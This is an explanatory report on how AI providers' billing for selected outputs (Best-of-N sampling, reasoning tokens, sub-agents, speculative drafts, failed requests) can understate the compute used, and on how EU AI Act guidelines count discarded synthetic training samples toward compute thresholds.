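# Billing for selected outputs and the auditing of AI compute

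## How one answer produces a bill and a compute record

AI companies charge customers for text, images or finished tasks, while governments have begun to regulate AI by compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company's chips perform. The bill may not reflect all the compute used when a model produces more than the customer receives. For example, a company can have its model answer the same question sixteen times, return the best answer and discard the rest. If it charges only for the returned answer, the bill reflects only a small part of the compute used. How much this matters for oversight depends on who is counting compute and which records they use.

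### Tokens and operations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. One run of the model over its input is called a forward pass. The model can process the customer's request, or prompt, in a single pass because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start. Each token of the answer depends on the tokens before it, so the model needs about 2,000 more passes to write a 2,000-token answer.

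The amount of compute this takes depends on the model's size. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying them by the numbers that represent the text. For each token, a parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, the unit in which the field counts AI compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, therefore puts a forward pass at about two FLOP per active parameter per token. Many large models send each token through only some of their subnetworks, and the parameters in the others are inactive and add no operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so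 training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token in total.

These rules give an architecture-based estimate (Erben and colleagues call it "parameter-based"), which multiplies the model's active parameters by the number of tokens it processed, and by two or six. A hardware-based estimate instead multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of peak speed they achieved. For training runs, Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. However, a hardware-based estimate includes all the work the chips did, whatever its purpose, while the accuracy of an architecture-based estimate is limited by the accuracy of its token count.

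### Best-of-N sampling

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. Best-of-*N* sampling uses this variation to get a better answer. As *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it, the system draws *N* responses *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ to a prompt *x* independently from the model. A second model, the reward model, gives each response a score *r*(*x*, *y*ᵢ), and the system returns the highest-scoring response. The reward model may have learned to predict which answers people prefer, or whether mathematics or code is correct. A larger *N* raises the expected score of the returned answer but takes more compute.

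Each complete output the model generates for a request is a candidate. The selected output is the candidate that goes to the customer, and a candidate that nobody receives or keeps is a discarded generation. The same procedure can choose material for training a model, and the selected outputs are then the ones the developer keeps. Erben and colleagues describe such a training recipe, in which a capable model grades a pool of responses and only a subset goes on to the next steps.

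The idea is several years old. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits Cobbe and colleagues with the standard form, in which a trained verifier ranks many solutions to a mathematics problem. The survey's early example from programming is AlphaCode, which sampled a large number of programs, then filtered and grouped them by behaviour to leave a few to submit. Some versions use no reward model and instead take a majority vote among the candidates' final answers. According to the survey, more candidates improve the final answer only if they differ enough from one another and the selector is reliable.

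Researchers commonly run such tests with 16 candidates or more. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, generated 16 candidates per prompt and estimated how well the system would have done if each of 113 reward models had picked the reply. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using computing equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. Anthropic added that the model it had just released to customers did not offer this method, so the laboratory figure of 256 does not show how much computing a paying customer's request used at the time.

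Best-of-N is easy to confuse with another way of using more compute on an answer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) distinguishes parallel scaling, where a model samples several outputs and returns one, from serial scaling, where it writes a single much longer output. Reasoning models use serial scaling. They write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and the customer may never see it. OpenAI, for example, hides its models' raw reasoning and bills the reasoning tokens as output. This hidden reasoning is still part of the candidate that the customer gets, whereas a discarded generation is a whole separate attempt.

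### One request, sixteen candidates

Take an imaginary model with 100 billion active parameters. At two FLOP per parameter, each token costs it 2e11 FLOP, where 2e11 means a 2 followed by eleven zeros. A customer sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The model reads it once and writes 16 candidates of 2,000 tokens each:

- Reading the prompt: 1,000 tokens × 2e11 = 2e14 FLOP.
- Writing the candidates: 32,000 tokens × 2e11 = 6.4e15 FLOP.
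- Total: 33,000 tokens, or 6.6e15 FLOP.

The customer receives one answer. Someone who knew the model's size but saw only the prompt and that answer would count 3,000 tokens and estimate 6e14 FLOP, one-eleventh of the compute actually used.

The gap is 11 and not 16 because the candidates share one reading of the prompt. This is realistic, as *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) notes, because every candidate has the same prompt and serving software can reuse the stored results of reading it. For a prompt of *P* tokens and *N* candidates of *L* tokens each, the true count exceeds the visible one by a factor of (*P* + *NL*) / (*P* + *L*). With a very short prompt, the factor is close to 16. If the customer had attached a 100,000-token document to the same question, the factor would fall to about 1.3, because the document would account for most of the tokens processed.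 Best-of-N therefore hides the largest share of computing when prompts are short and answers are long.

The example leaves out the compute used for scoring. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* calls this overhead comparatively small because a reward model produces a single number however long the answer is. That is a fair point about waiting time, but the scorer still has to read every candidate, which adds operations. If a scorer with 8 billion parameters read the prompt and answer together for each of 16 candidates, it would process 48,000 tokens and add about 7.7e14 FLOP. That is 12% of the compute used for generation, and more than the whole visible answer took. A scorer as large as the model would add 9.6e15 FLOP and more than double the total. A scorer of that size is plausible, since Anthropic lists a second copy of Claude, asked to check the first one's work, among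 the ways to pick a winner.

The example also leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. At these lengths the omission is minor. Erben and colleagues tested the simple rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The rule gave 3.8e25 FLOP for training, about 6% below the 4.06e25 from a detailed calculation. For texts beyond 100,000 tokens, they advise using a fuller formula.

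A third simplification, that every candidate is finished, can by contrast overstate the compute used. Some systems stop weak candidates early, as in Speculative Rejection, the survey's example. A provider that did this would use less than 6.6e15 FLOP, and the size of the reduction would depend on how early it stopped them.

### Three ways to charge

Most sellers of language models use per-token billing, charging one rate for each token the model reads and a higher rate for each token it writes. OpenAI's published formula multiplies the number of input tokens, cached input tokens (text the system has recently processed and stored) and output tokens by each type's rate, then adds the results. In OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*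 sets prices the same way, with one output rate covering both the response and the reasoning.

At the Astra rates, the customer in the example would pay 8.8 cents for the prompt and the returned answer. Charging for all sixteen candidates would bring the bill to about $1.29. These prices only give a sense of scale, since the 100-billion-parameter model is imaginary. The second bill is nearly 15 times the first, though it covers only 11 times as much compute, because an output token costs five times as much as an input token while the two-FLOP rule treats them alike. So even a complete per-token bill is not proportional to compute, and converting dollars to operations requires recovering the token counts first.

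Per-output billing sets a fixed price for each returned result, however much the model generated to obtain it. fal, a company that hosts image and video models, typically charges by the image, by the megapixel or by the second of video, and only for successful outputs. The software company Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin on similar terms. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an outcome costs $0.99, and the customer pays for one outcome per conversation even if the agent takes several actions. One common outcome is a resolution, where the person asks for no further help after the agent's last answer. The price does not depend on the number of candidate outputs or include a token count, so an outsider would have to guess how many tokens the average resolution used.

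In chip-hour rental, the customer pays by the chip-hour, which is one AI chip used or reserved for one hour. The seller is often a cloud company that owns the data centre, and the customer may be a model provider, a company that develops or serves a model. The boundary between renting chips and buying outputs is not sharp. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* covers both serverless use, where customers share a running service, and dedicated deployments. fal charges per second of chip time for models that have no fixed output price.

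The example can also be measured in chip time. Erben and colleagues give the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as close to 1e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips ran at 40% of peak, all sixteen candidates would take about 16.5 chip-seconds, and one candidate would take 1.5. The renter pays for all 16.5 chip-seconds whatever happens to the text afterwards. What can be learned about that time from the cloud company's own records is a separate question.

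### Three records of the same request

A single request can therefore appear in three records, kept by different people. The invoice states what the customer must pay. The provider's internal usage log records what the system did, for use by its engineers and accountants. A compute account, where one exists, records operations or chip time for a regulator or an auditor. Here is what each would contain for the sixteen-candidate request if the provider charged per token and only for the returned answer.

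| Record | Usual unit | Entry for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's invoice | Billed tokens and dollars | 3,000 tokens, $0.088 |
| Provider's usage log | Tokens processed, by model and time | 33,000 tokens, if the log covers every candidate |
| Compute account | FLOP or chip-hours | 6.6e15 FLOP from a full log; 6e14 FLOP from the invoice |

The provider has its own reasons to keep the log complete. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to account carefully for its compute because compute is so expensive. The provider produces the invoice by applying its pricing rules to such logs, and the compute account can draw on either the logs or the invoice.

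Errors can make the bill and the compute record disagree even when nobody discards any output. In *Gpt-5.6*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who runs chess games between language models described a reply consisting of one four-character move. The usage data listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens in total, and the user's charges matched output totals of that size. Other users reproduced the pattern. OpenAI's support staff passed the reports on for investigation but did not confirm the cause in the thread. If the users are right, the invoices overstated the work, whereas the bill in the sixteen-candidate example understates it. Either way, the number of billed tokens depends on a counter and a pricing rule, and it can differ from the number the model generated.

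### Why governance counts compute

Compute interests regulators largely because they can measure it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to build verification around compute: advanced AI requires it; the data centres that supply it are large enough to detect; chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that a state can withhold; their capacity is quantifiable; and few companies make or own the most advanced ones. The board says outsiders could verify the amount of compute, and how it is divided between training and running models, now or in the near future. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

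Legal duties now depend on such counts. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider must notify the Commission. The threshold applies to compute used to build a model, not to answer customers, and it would take about 1.5 billion copies of the sixteen-candidate example to add up to 1e25 FLOP.

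Inference compute, the operations a model performs to produce an answer, has become harder to ignore. Erben and colleagues warn that the link between a model's initial training compute and its abilities has weakened, partly because developers now get better results by using more compute when the model runs, and partly because they train models on text that other models generated. Both practices generate a lot of text, and developers can keep some of it and discard the rest.

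### The argument in four steps

Put together, these facts suggest a way in which computing could escape the count. The conclusion needs every one of the steps before it.

1. **The provider generates more than it returns.** In the example, the model writes 32,000 tokens and the customer receives 2,000.
2. **The provider charges only for what it returns.** The invoice covers the prompt and one answer, 3,000 tokens out of the 33,000 that the model processed.
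3. **Someone infers compute from the charges.** An auditor or researcher without better records works back from the bill to a number of tokens, then multiplies by two FLOP for each active parameter.
4. **The discarded generations are therefore missing from the account.** The estimate comes to 6e14 FLOP, and the other 6e15 appear nowhere in it.

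## Which discarded generations customers pay for

The second step of the argument, that a provider charges only for the output it returns, is true of only some services, depending mainly on who decided to generate the extra text. Customers who ask for several candidates generally pay for all of them. A provider that loses work through its own fault usually bears the cost, and one that sells results at a fixed price can make extra attempts without changing the bill. OpenAI's documents cover most of these cases, but other providers may bill differently.

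### Candidates the customer asks for

Developers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. Each answer comes with a usage report that lists the tokens involved. OpenAI's older chat API has a setting called *n* that sets how many answers the model writes for one prompt. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for that API, the customer pays for the tokens in all of the answers. The customer receives every answer and chooses among them, so it pays for the ones it discards. A contributor to the forum thread *In non-stream mode, when choices have multiple returns* adds that the customer pays for the prompt only once.

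OpenAI's newer models reject the setting, even with a value of one. A customer who wants sixteen candidates from them can send the same prompt sixteen times. For the example request, that would cost $1.41 at Astra rates, less any discount for cached input. OpenAI bills these as sixteen ordinary requests, even if the customer's software immediately deletes fifteen of the answers.

An older setting, best_of, is much closer to the case in the argument because OpenAI itself chose the output. According to OpenAI's *Create completion*, the server generated up to 20 candidates and returned the one with the highest log probability per token, which is roughly the one whose wording the model found most likely on average. This needed no separate scorer because a model already computes those probabilities as it writes.

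The customer paid for the candidates it never saw. In the forum thread *Pricing based on actual or requested output length*, a customer quoted OpenAI's pricing page of the time, which gave the most tokens a request could use and be billed for:

*P* + *M* × max(*n*, best_of)

Here *P* is the length of the prompt and *M* is the customer's limit on one completion, both in tokens. With a 200-token prompt, a limit of 900 tokens and best_of set to 3, the bill could cover 2,900 tokens, of which the customer would see at most 1,100. The same page described the charge as covering outputs "returned by the API", which would exclude the rejected candidates, but the formula includes them. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* still warns customers that setting best_of to 3 can generate up to three times the limit.

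This feature is now mostly obsolete. OpenAI's reference page lists three models that work with it, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. The feature was a commercial form of Best-of-*N* in which customers also paid for the discarded generations.

### Hidden reasoning and unfinished answers

Hidden reasoning, which OpenAI and Google bill at the output rate, can use far more tokens than the visible answer. The thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. The total can be slightly higher because models also generate a few invisible formatting tokens. A reasoning model may try several approaches to a problem and drop most of them before it answers. The customer also pays for the dropped approaches,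 although they are all part of a single candidate answer.

Sometimes the customer pays for a whole output and receives nothing. Customers can cap the number of tokens a model generates, and a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning stops without writing an answer. OpenAI warns that the customer may then owe money for the prompt and the reasoning, and suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. One user in the *Gpt-5.6* thread tested this in July 2026. GPT-5.5 reached a cap of 4,096 tokens before it wrote anything visible, and OpenAI charged 12.3 cents, the full price of 4,096 output tokens and a short prompt.

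The rules are less clear when a customer abandons a request midway. Many applications stream answers, sending the text piece by piece as the model writes it and the token totals in a final message. OpenAI warns that this message may never arrive if the connection breaks, so the customer's records can have a gap even if OpenAI's are complete. In that warning, OpenAI does not say whether the model keeps writing after the break, or whether the customer pays for text it could no longer receive. For training jobs, OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* explicitly states that a customer who cancels pays for the work done up to that point.

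### Pro models and pro mode

OpenAI has charged for extra computing per answer in two ways. For its older pro models, it charges a higher price per token. OpenAI's *o3-pro* describes that model only as a version of o3 with more compute, and some requests take several minutes. In OpenAI's *Pricing*, a list from September 2026, o3-pro costs ten times as much per token as o3, GPT-5.4 Pro twelve times as much as GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro six times as much as GPT-5.5.

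The prices do not support reading these multiples as numbers of candidates. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro both cost $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens. The multiple fell from twelve to six only because the ordinary model's price doubled.

OpenAI also does not state in these documents whether a pro model's token count includes attempts that the customer never sees. If the count excludes them, the higher rate may cover their cost while the invoice omits them. At twelve times the Astra rates, the 3,000 visible tokens in the sixteen-candidate example would cost $1.06, close to the $1.29 that all 33,000 tokens would cost at the normal rates, but the invoice would list only 3,000 tokens.

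For pro mode, an option on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, OpenAI instead adds up the tokens from the model work behind the final answer and bills them at the model's standard rates. On the natural reading, this total includes rejected attempts, so the second step of the argument fails here too. But OpenAI does not explain what the work consists of. Pro mode could sample candidates in parallel, write one very long chain of reasoning, or have the model revise a draft several times, and the billing rule would fit any of these. It is also unclear whether the total includes a scoring model's input tokens, if there is such a model.

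Some customers will soon have to make this change. The older gpt-5-pro and o3-pro shut down on 11 December 2026, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in pro mode as the replacement. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro were not on OpenAI's November list of coming retirements, so both ways of charging remain in use for now.

A single total is hard to interpret when it looks wrong. The users in *Gpt-5.6* who found unexpectedly large output counts had to consider whether hidden samples or parallel chains had produced them. One user ruled this out with a run that stopped at its cap of exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens while the usage report listed 273,250 output tokens. If the model had generated all those tokens, the cap should have stopped it much earlier. That reasoning holds if the cap applies to all attempts together, as OpenAI's description suggests. A count of attempts in the usage report would have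 answered the question without an experiment.

### Sub-agents

Multi-agent products split a task among several copies of a model, or among different models, and then combine the results. All the findings of these extra workers, or sub-agents, may go into the answer, so their work is not necessarily wasted. One use suggested in OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide to a test feature of its GPT-5.6 models, is to explore separate approaches to a problem at the same time. When the main agent then rejects an approach, the text generated for it is much like a discarded candidate.

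By default the feature runs up to three sub-agents at once, with no fixed limit on how many it creates during a task. OpenAI encrypts the messages between them, so the customer cannot read everything they exchange. The guide includes a warning that sub-agents can increase token use, but it has no rule for billing them.

OpenAI is more explicit about its Agents API. According to OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, each model call is billed at ordinary token prices, and customers should include sub-agents' calls and retries when they estimate costs. The usage records identify which sub-agent did each piece of work, more detail than pro mode offers. But OpenAI describes the figures as best-effort and says they "are not a final bill". They can be missing or change later, and a missing figure does not mean that the sub-agent used no tokens.

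Anthropic also meters each agent separately. In a test in one of its tutorials, a team with an expensive coordinating model and cheap search workers processed about as much text as a single expensive agent. The team cost roughly 2.5 times less because between 84% and 98% of its input tokens were billed at the workers' rate. An auditor who inferred token counts from the two bills at a single price would wrongly conclude that the team had processed far less text. Even with tokens listed by model, the auditor would need each model's size to estimate FLOP, and the bill does not include it.

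### Rejected drafts

A provider can also discard pieces of text too small to count as candidates. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one forward pass. The large model accepts the draft tokens in order until it rejects one, then replaces that token with its own and discards the rest of the draft. In the standard version, if the small model gave a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the large model accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). After a rejection, it draws the replacement from a corrected distribution, so that the finished text has the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

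The method saves time but increases the arithmetic. A large model that writes one token at a time spends much of that time fetching its parameters from memory, so checking a few tokens together takes little longer than writing one. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens per round and the large model accepts each with probability 0.8. On average it accepts

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 2.36

draft tokens and adds one of its own, which makes 3.36 tokens per round. To do this it processes five tokens: the four drafts and the last token of the text so far. A 2,000-token answer then takes about 595 rounds, in which the large model processes about 2,975 tokens and drops roughly 975 drafts. Its compute for writing is almost 50% higher than an estimate from the answer's length would suggest, and the small model's work comes on top.

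OpenAI's usage reports have no field for drafts that its own systems make, and its guide to counting tokens does not mention them. If a provider bills only for the tokens in the finished text, the customer pays nothing extra for rejected drafts, though the price per token may well include the cost of making them.

OpenAI charges for the rejected part of a draft when the customer supplies the draft. Its Predicted Outputs feature lets a customer who wants a small change to a file submit the old version as a guess at the answer. OpenAI bills any predicted tokens that do not appear in the answer as output tokens and lists them separately in the usage report. If the customer submits a 1,000-token file, and the model keeps 900 of those tokens and writes 50 new ones, the answer is 950 tokens long but the customer pays for 1,050 output tokens. OpenAI does not bill for rejected tokens that came from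 a small model, although the large model does similar checking in both cases.

### Work lost in failures

A failed request may have used no computing or a great deal. A server can reject a badly formed request before the model runs, or crash after the model has written thousands of tokens. A safety filter can block an image that the model has already finished.

According to a copy of Google's FAQ hosted by Apidog, Google does not charge for the tokens in a request that ends in a 400 error (a faulty request) or a 500 error (a server fault). The request still counts against the customer's quota, so it leaves a trace. But Ngyn_An, who asked on Google's developer forum, in *Are failed or pending requests using OpenAI-compatible Gemini API endpoints billed?*, was told that a request the server had accepted and processed might count as usage even if it failed during execution.

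Image companies have similar rules. Black Forest Labs says in *Do I Get Charged for Failed API Calls?* that it does not charge when a request ends in an error. In *Imagen 3.0 Model Failure Pricing Implications*, Arj asked whether Google charges for images that fail because capacity ran out or the content is prohibited. The reply, which is forum advice and not a contract term, was that Google generally should not. If that is right, and Google's content filter blocks images after they are finished, Google has generated complete images that nobody receives or pays for.

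In OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, a model answered a customer's practice problems, a grader scored the answers, and OpenAI adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training on a model called o4-mini, so the customer paid for the time spent generating every answer, whether it scored well or badly. If the grader was also an OpenAI model, the customer paid for the tokens it used as well.

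OpenAI did not charge for work lost through its own errors. In its example, a job trains for two hours, saves a copy of the model, trains for another hour and then fails. The customer pays $200 for the first two hours and nothing for the third. If the customer had cancelled the job at the same moment, it would have paid for all three hours, although the amount of computing would have been the same.

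Successful jobs also included unbilled time. In another of OpenAI's examples, a job took six hours from start to finish, and the customer paid for four. The job spent some of the other two hours in a queue, but the last half hour went to safety evaluations of the new model, which use compute.

This service is also closing. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini's shutdown for 23 October 2026, and its November price list no longer includes training on the model. The remaining fine-tuning customers cannot start new jobs of any kind from 6 January 2027.

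### The cases compared

The table sets out what happens to the extra work in each case. "Not stated" means that the billing documents leave the point open.

| Case | Generated | Returned | Counted in the usage report | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* answers (older OpenAI models) | *n* answers | All of them | All tokens | All tokens |
| best_of (its models now retired) | Up to 20 candidates | The best one or few | Not stated, but all use up the token quota | All tokens |
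| Hidden reasoning | Reasoning and an answer | The answer, or nothing if the cap comes first | Both, with reasoning itemised | Both, at the output rate |
| OpenAI's older pro models | Not stated | One answer | Not stated whether unseen attempts count | Listed tokens, at 6 to 12 times the ordinary model's rate |
| OpenAI's pro mode | Not stated | One answer | One total, without a number of attempts | The total, at standard rates |
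| Sub-agents (OpenAI's Agents API) | Work by all agents, including retries | The main agent's answer | By agent, but figures may be missing | All model calls, at token rates |
| Customer's predicted text | An answer, after checking the prediction | The answer | Rejected tokens listed separately | The answer and the rejected tokens |
| Provider's own drafts | Draft tokens and an answer | The answer | No field for drafts | Not stated |
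| Failed request | Anything from nothing to a full output | An error | At Google, counts against the quota | Usually nothing |
| Fine-tuning work lost in a failure | Answers and model updates | The last saved model | Not stated | Nothing |
| Image at a fixed price | One or more attempts | One image | One image | One price |

### One image, one attempt or four

The argument is strongest where the seller charges by the result, as fal does for many images and videos and Intercom does for resolved support cases. OpenAI used to sell more of its output this way. Metronome, a billing software company, lists OpenAI's DALL-E 3 at $0.04 per image, and OpenAI charged from $0.10 per second for Sora 2 video. OpenAI retired DALL-E 3 in May 2026 and set Sora 2's shutdown for 24 September. It charges by the token for its current image models, including $30 per million image output tokens.

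Suppose a company charges 4 cents per image, and each attempt costs it 1 cent in chip time. It keeps 3 cents if it returns the first attempt, but only breaks even if it makes four attempts and returns the best. The customer's invoice lists "one image, 4 cents" either way. When the company makes four attempts, the customer's payment covers the three discarded images, but the invoice doesn't show them. An auditor who multiplied the number of images sold by the compute for one attempt would then count only a quarter of the compute used.

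The company only has to cover its costs on average, not on every image. If 80% of its images take one attempt and 20% take four, the average is 1.6 attempts and the average cost is 1.6 cents. The company avoids a loss as long as *mc* ≤ *p*, where *m* is the average number of attempts per image, *c* is the cost per attempt and *p* is the price per image. An outsider who knew the cost per attempt could conclude from this condition that *m* is at most *p*/*c*, which is 4 in the example.

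That upper limit is not very informative, because it is the same for a company that averages 1.1 attempts and one that averages 3.9. It also relies on a cost that companies rarely publish and that falls as chips and software improve. The limit does not hold if the company sells at a loss to win customers.

Prices per token also vary for reasons mostly unrelated to compute. In OpenAI's September list, a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $25 for batch jobs that can wait, $50 at the standard rate and $100 in fast mode. All three take the same number of operations under the two-FLOP rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's output cost $30 per million tokens in July, when users worked through their bills in *Gpt-5.6*, and $20 in September under a promotion. These differences barely affect a compute estimate when the customer's records also list the number of tokens. A per-image invoice lists only the number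 of images, so an auditor has to get the number of attempts behind each one from the seller's logs.

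## Discarded samples in the legal count of training compute

A developer that generates training data with its own models has no customer to bill for that data. Whether its compute figures include the samples it discards depends on its internal records and on what the law requires it to count. For the largest models sold in the EU, discarded samples generally count.

The rule is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind AI companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and its powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and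 fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission does not appear to have amended the annex since it published the guidelines on 18 July 2025. In May 2026 its publication page for the guidelines listed only that version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm memo, dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but both dates look like mistakes because the memo describes the same threshold as the 2025 text. The memo also covers the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, and mentions no change to the compute thresholds.

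### Two definitions of training compute

The Commission defines training compute narrowly for one threshold and broadly for another. The narrow definition covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Providers use it to check whether they have a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. A model usually counts as one if its training compute exceeds 1e23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models must generally document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

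The broad definition covers the cumulative compute used to train the model. It applies to the 1e25 threshold, above which the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

Generating a synthetic sample does not change any parameters, so on a plain reading the narrow definition excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, whether or not the developer keeps the samples. Only the broad definition includes it. A provider cannot choose the narrow definition by asserting that its model is harmless, because the Commission prescribes the broad one for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk.

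According to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, a company that modifies a model someone else trained becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. Under the annex, the definition of compute depends on the type of model, so discarded samples would seem to count towards this fraction only for systemic-risk models.

### Which discarded samples count

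The Act supports a broad count. Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble, counts synthetic data generation toward the cumulative total, alongside pre-training (the long first stage of training) and fine-tuning. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list every such activity because techniques change quickly. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

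The annex explicitly applies this rule to discarded samples. If a model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the provider should count the forward passes that generated it, "including discarded data". In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and selects the top 10 for training. All 100 count, because the developer had to generate all of them to get those 10.

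The annex also lists work that providers may leave out.

| Work | Counts towards 1e25? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | Contributes directly |
| Generating private synthetic data that the developer keeps | Yes | Contributes to capabilities |
| Generating the samples discarded along the way | Yes | Necessary to obtain the kept ones |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | May be indistinguishable from other public data |
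| Failed experiments in generating synthetic data | No | Helps only through lessons people learn |
| Exploratory research into better training methods | No | Helps only through lessons people learn |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | Only diagnostic |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | None given |
| Training a reward model or other auxiliary model | No | None given |
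| Recomputing activations | No | Only saves memory |

In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another model, its parent, which is often much larger. The backward pass needs activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and compute them again. Recomputing them can add almost a whole forward pass, or up to a third more arithmetic, without teaching the model anything more.

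Discarded samples are hard to distinguish from failed experiments. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of a trillion tokens each, trains on one batch and deletes the other nine. If the nine were failed experiments that only taught the staff what to avoid, one trillion tokens count. If the developer generated ten batches in order to pick the best, all ten trillion count. The computation is the same in both cases, so a regulator would need to know why the developer generated each batch.

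Publishing synthetic data could also reduce the count. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because it can be hard to tell apart from other public data. A developer can identify the data it generated itself, but the exclusion makes no exception for that data. On the wording alone, a developer could put its selected samples online and leave out all the compute used to generate them, including the compute spent on discarded samples. Developers would probably be reluctant to do this because it would give the data to their competitors.

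The annex does not settle whether the compute used to choose the samples counts. Its list of exclusions includes training a reward model but not running one over the candidates. Selection improves the kept data, so the general rule suggests that providers should count the compute it uses.

### What each formula includes

Providers may use any method to estimate training compute. The Commission describes the two common ones, starting with the hardware-based formula:

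*C* = *N* · *L* · *H* · *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they ran in seconds, *H* their peak speed in FLOP per second and *U* the average share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak speed of 3e14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the total is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3e14 × 0.5, or about 1e23 FLOP.

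The architecture-based formula, for large language models that use all their parameters on every token, is:

*C* ≈ 6 · *P* · *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Another of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5e22 FLOP, a little below the 1e23 threshold.

The hardware formula counts all the work the chips did, so it includes discarded samples if *N* and *L* cover the chips that generated the data as well as those that trained the model. These may be different chips, and the generation may have finished months before training began. In that case, a provider that starts counting on the first day of training misses all the compute used to generate the data.

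The architecture formula misses discarded samples because they are not among the *D* tokens the model trained on. It also misses the work of generating the kept samples, since the factor of six covers only the passes through the model in training. The provider has to add a second term, which follows from the rule of two FLOP per parameter for a forward pass:

*C* ≈ 6 · *P* · *D* + 2 · *G* · *T*

*G* is the number of active parameters in the model that generated the data, and *T* is the number of tokens it wrote, including the ones the developer discarded.

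The hardware formula can also give the wrong total if its inputs don't match how the chips ran. Chips often achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when generating text than when training a model, because they spend more time fetching parameters from memory. If the generating chips ran at 20% of peak and the provider assumed the 40% it measured during training, it would report twice the true compute for the synthetic data. The Commission lets providers apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. The value of *H* also has to match the number format the chips used, because the Commission counts every operation equally regardless of format and, as Erben and colleagues note, chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

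Erben and colleagues point out that hardware records have a more basic limit, because they do not show what each operation was for. If a developer runs evaluations on the same chips that generate data, chip time alone will not separate the excluded work from the work that counts, so the developer also needs a log of its jobs. Anyone checking from outside, for instance through a cloud company's usage records, would have the same problem.

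### A model on either side of the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which are synthetic. To get these, the developer had a 400-billion-parameter model write ten trillion tokens, kept the best tenth and published none of it. Both models use all their parameters for every token.

- Training: 6 × 1e11 × 1.5e13 = 9e24 FLOP.
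- Generating the kept tokens: 2 × 4e11 × 1e12 = 8e23 FLOP.
- Generating the discarded tokens: 2 × 4e11 × 9e12 = 7.2e24 FLOP.

If the developer counts only the samples it kept, the total is 9.8e24 FLOP, just under the threshold of 1e25. Counting all the samples gives 1.7e25, and the presumption of systemic risk applies.

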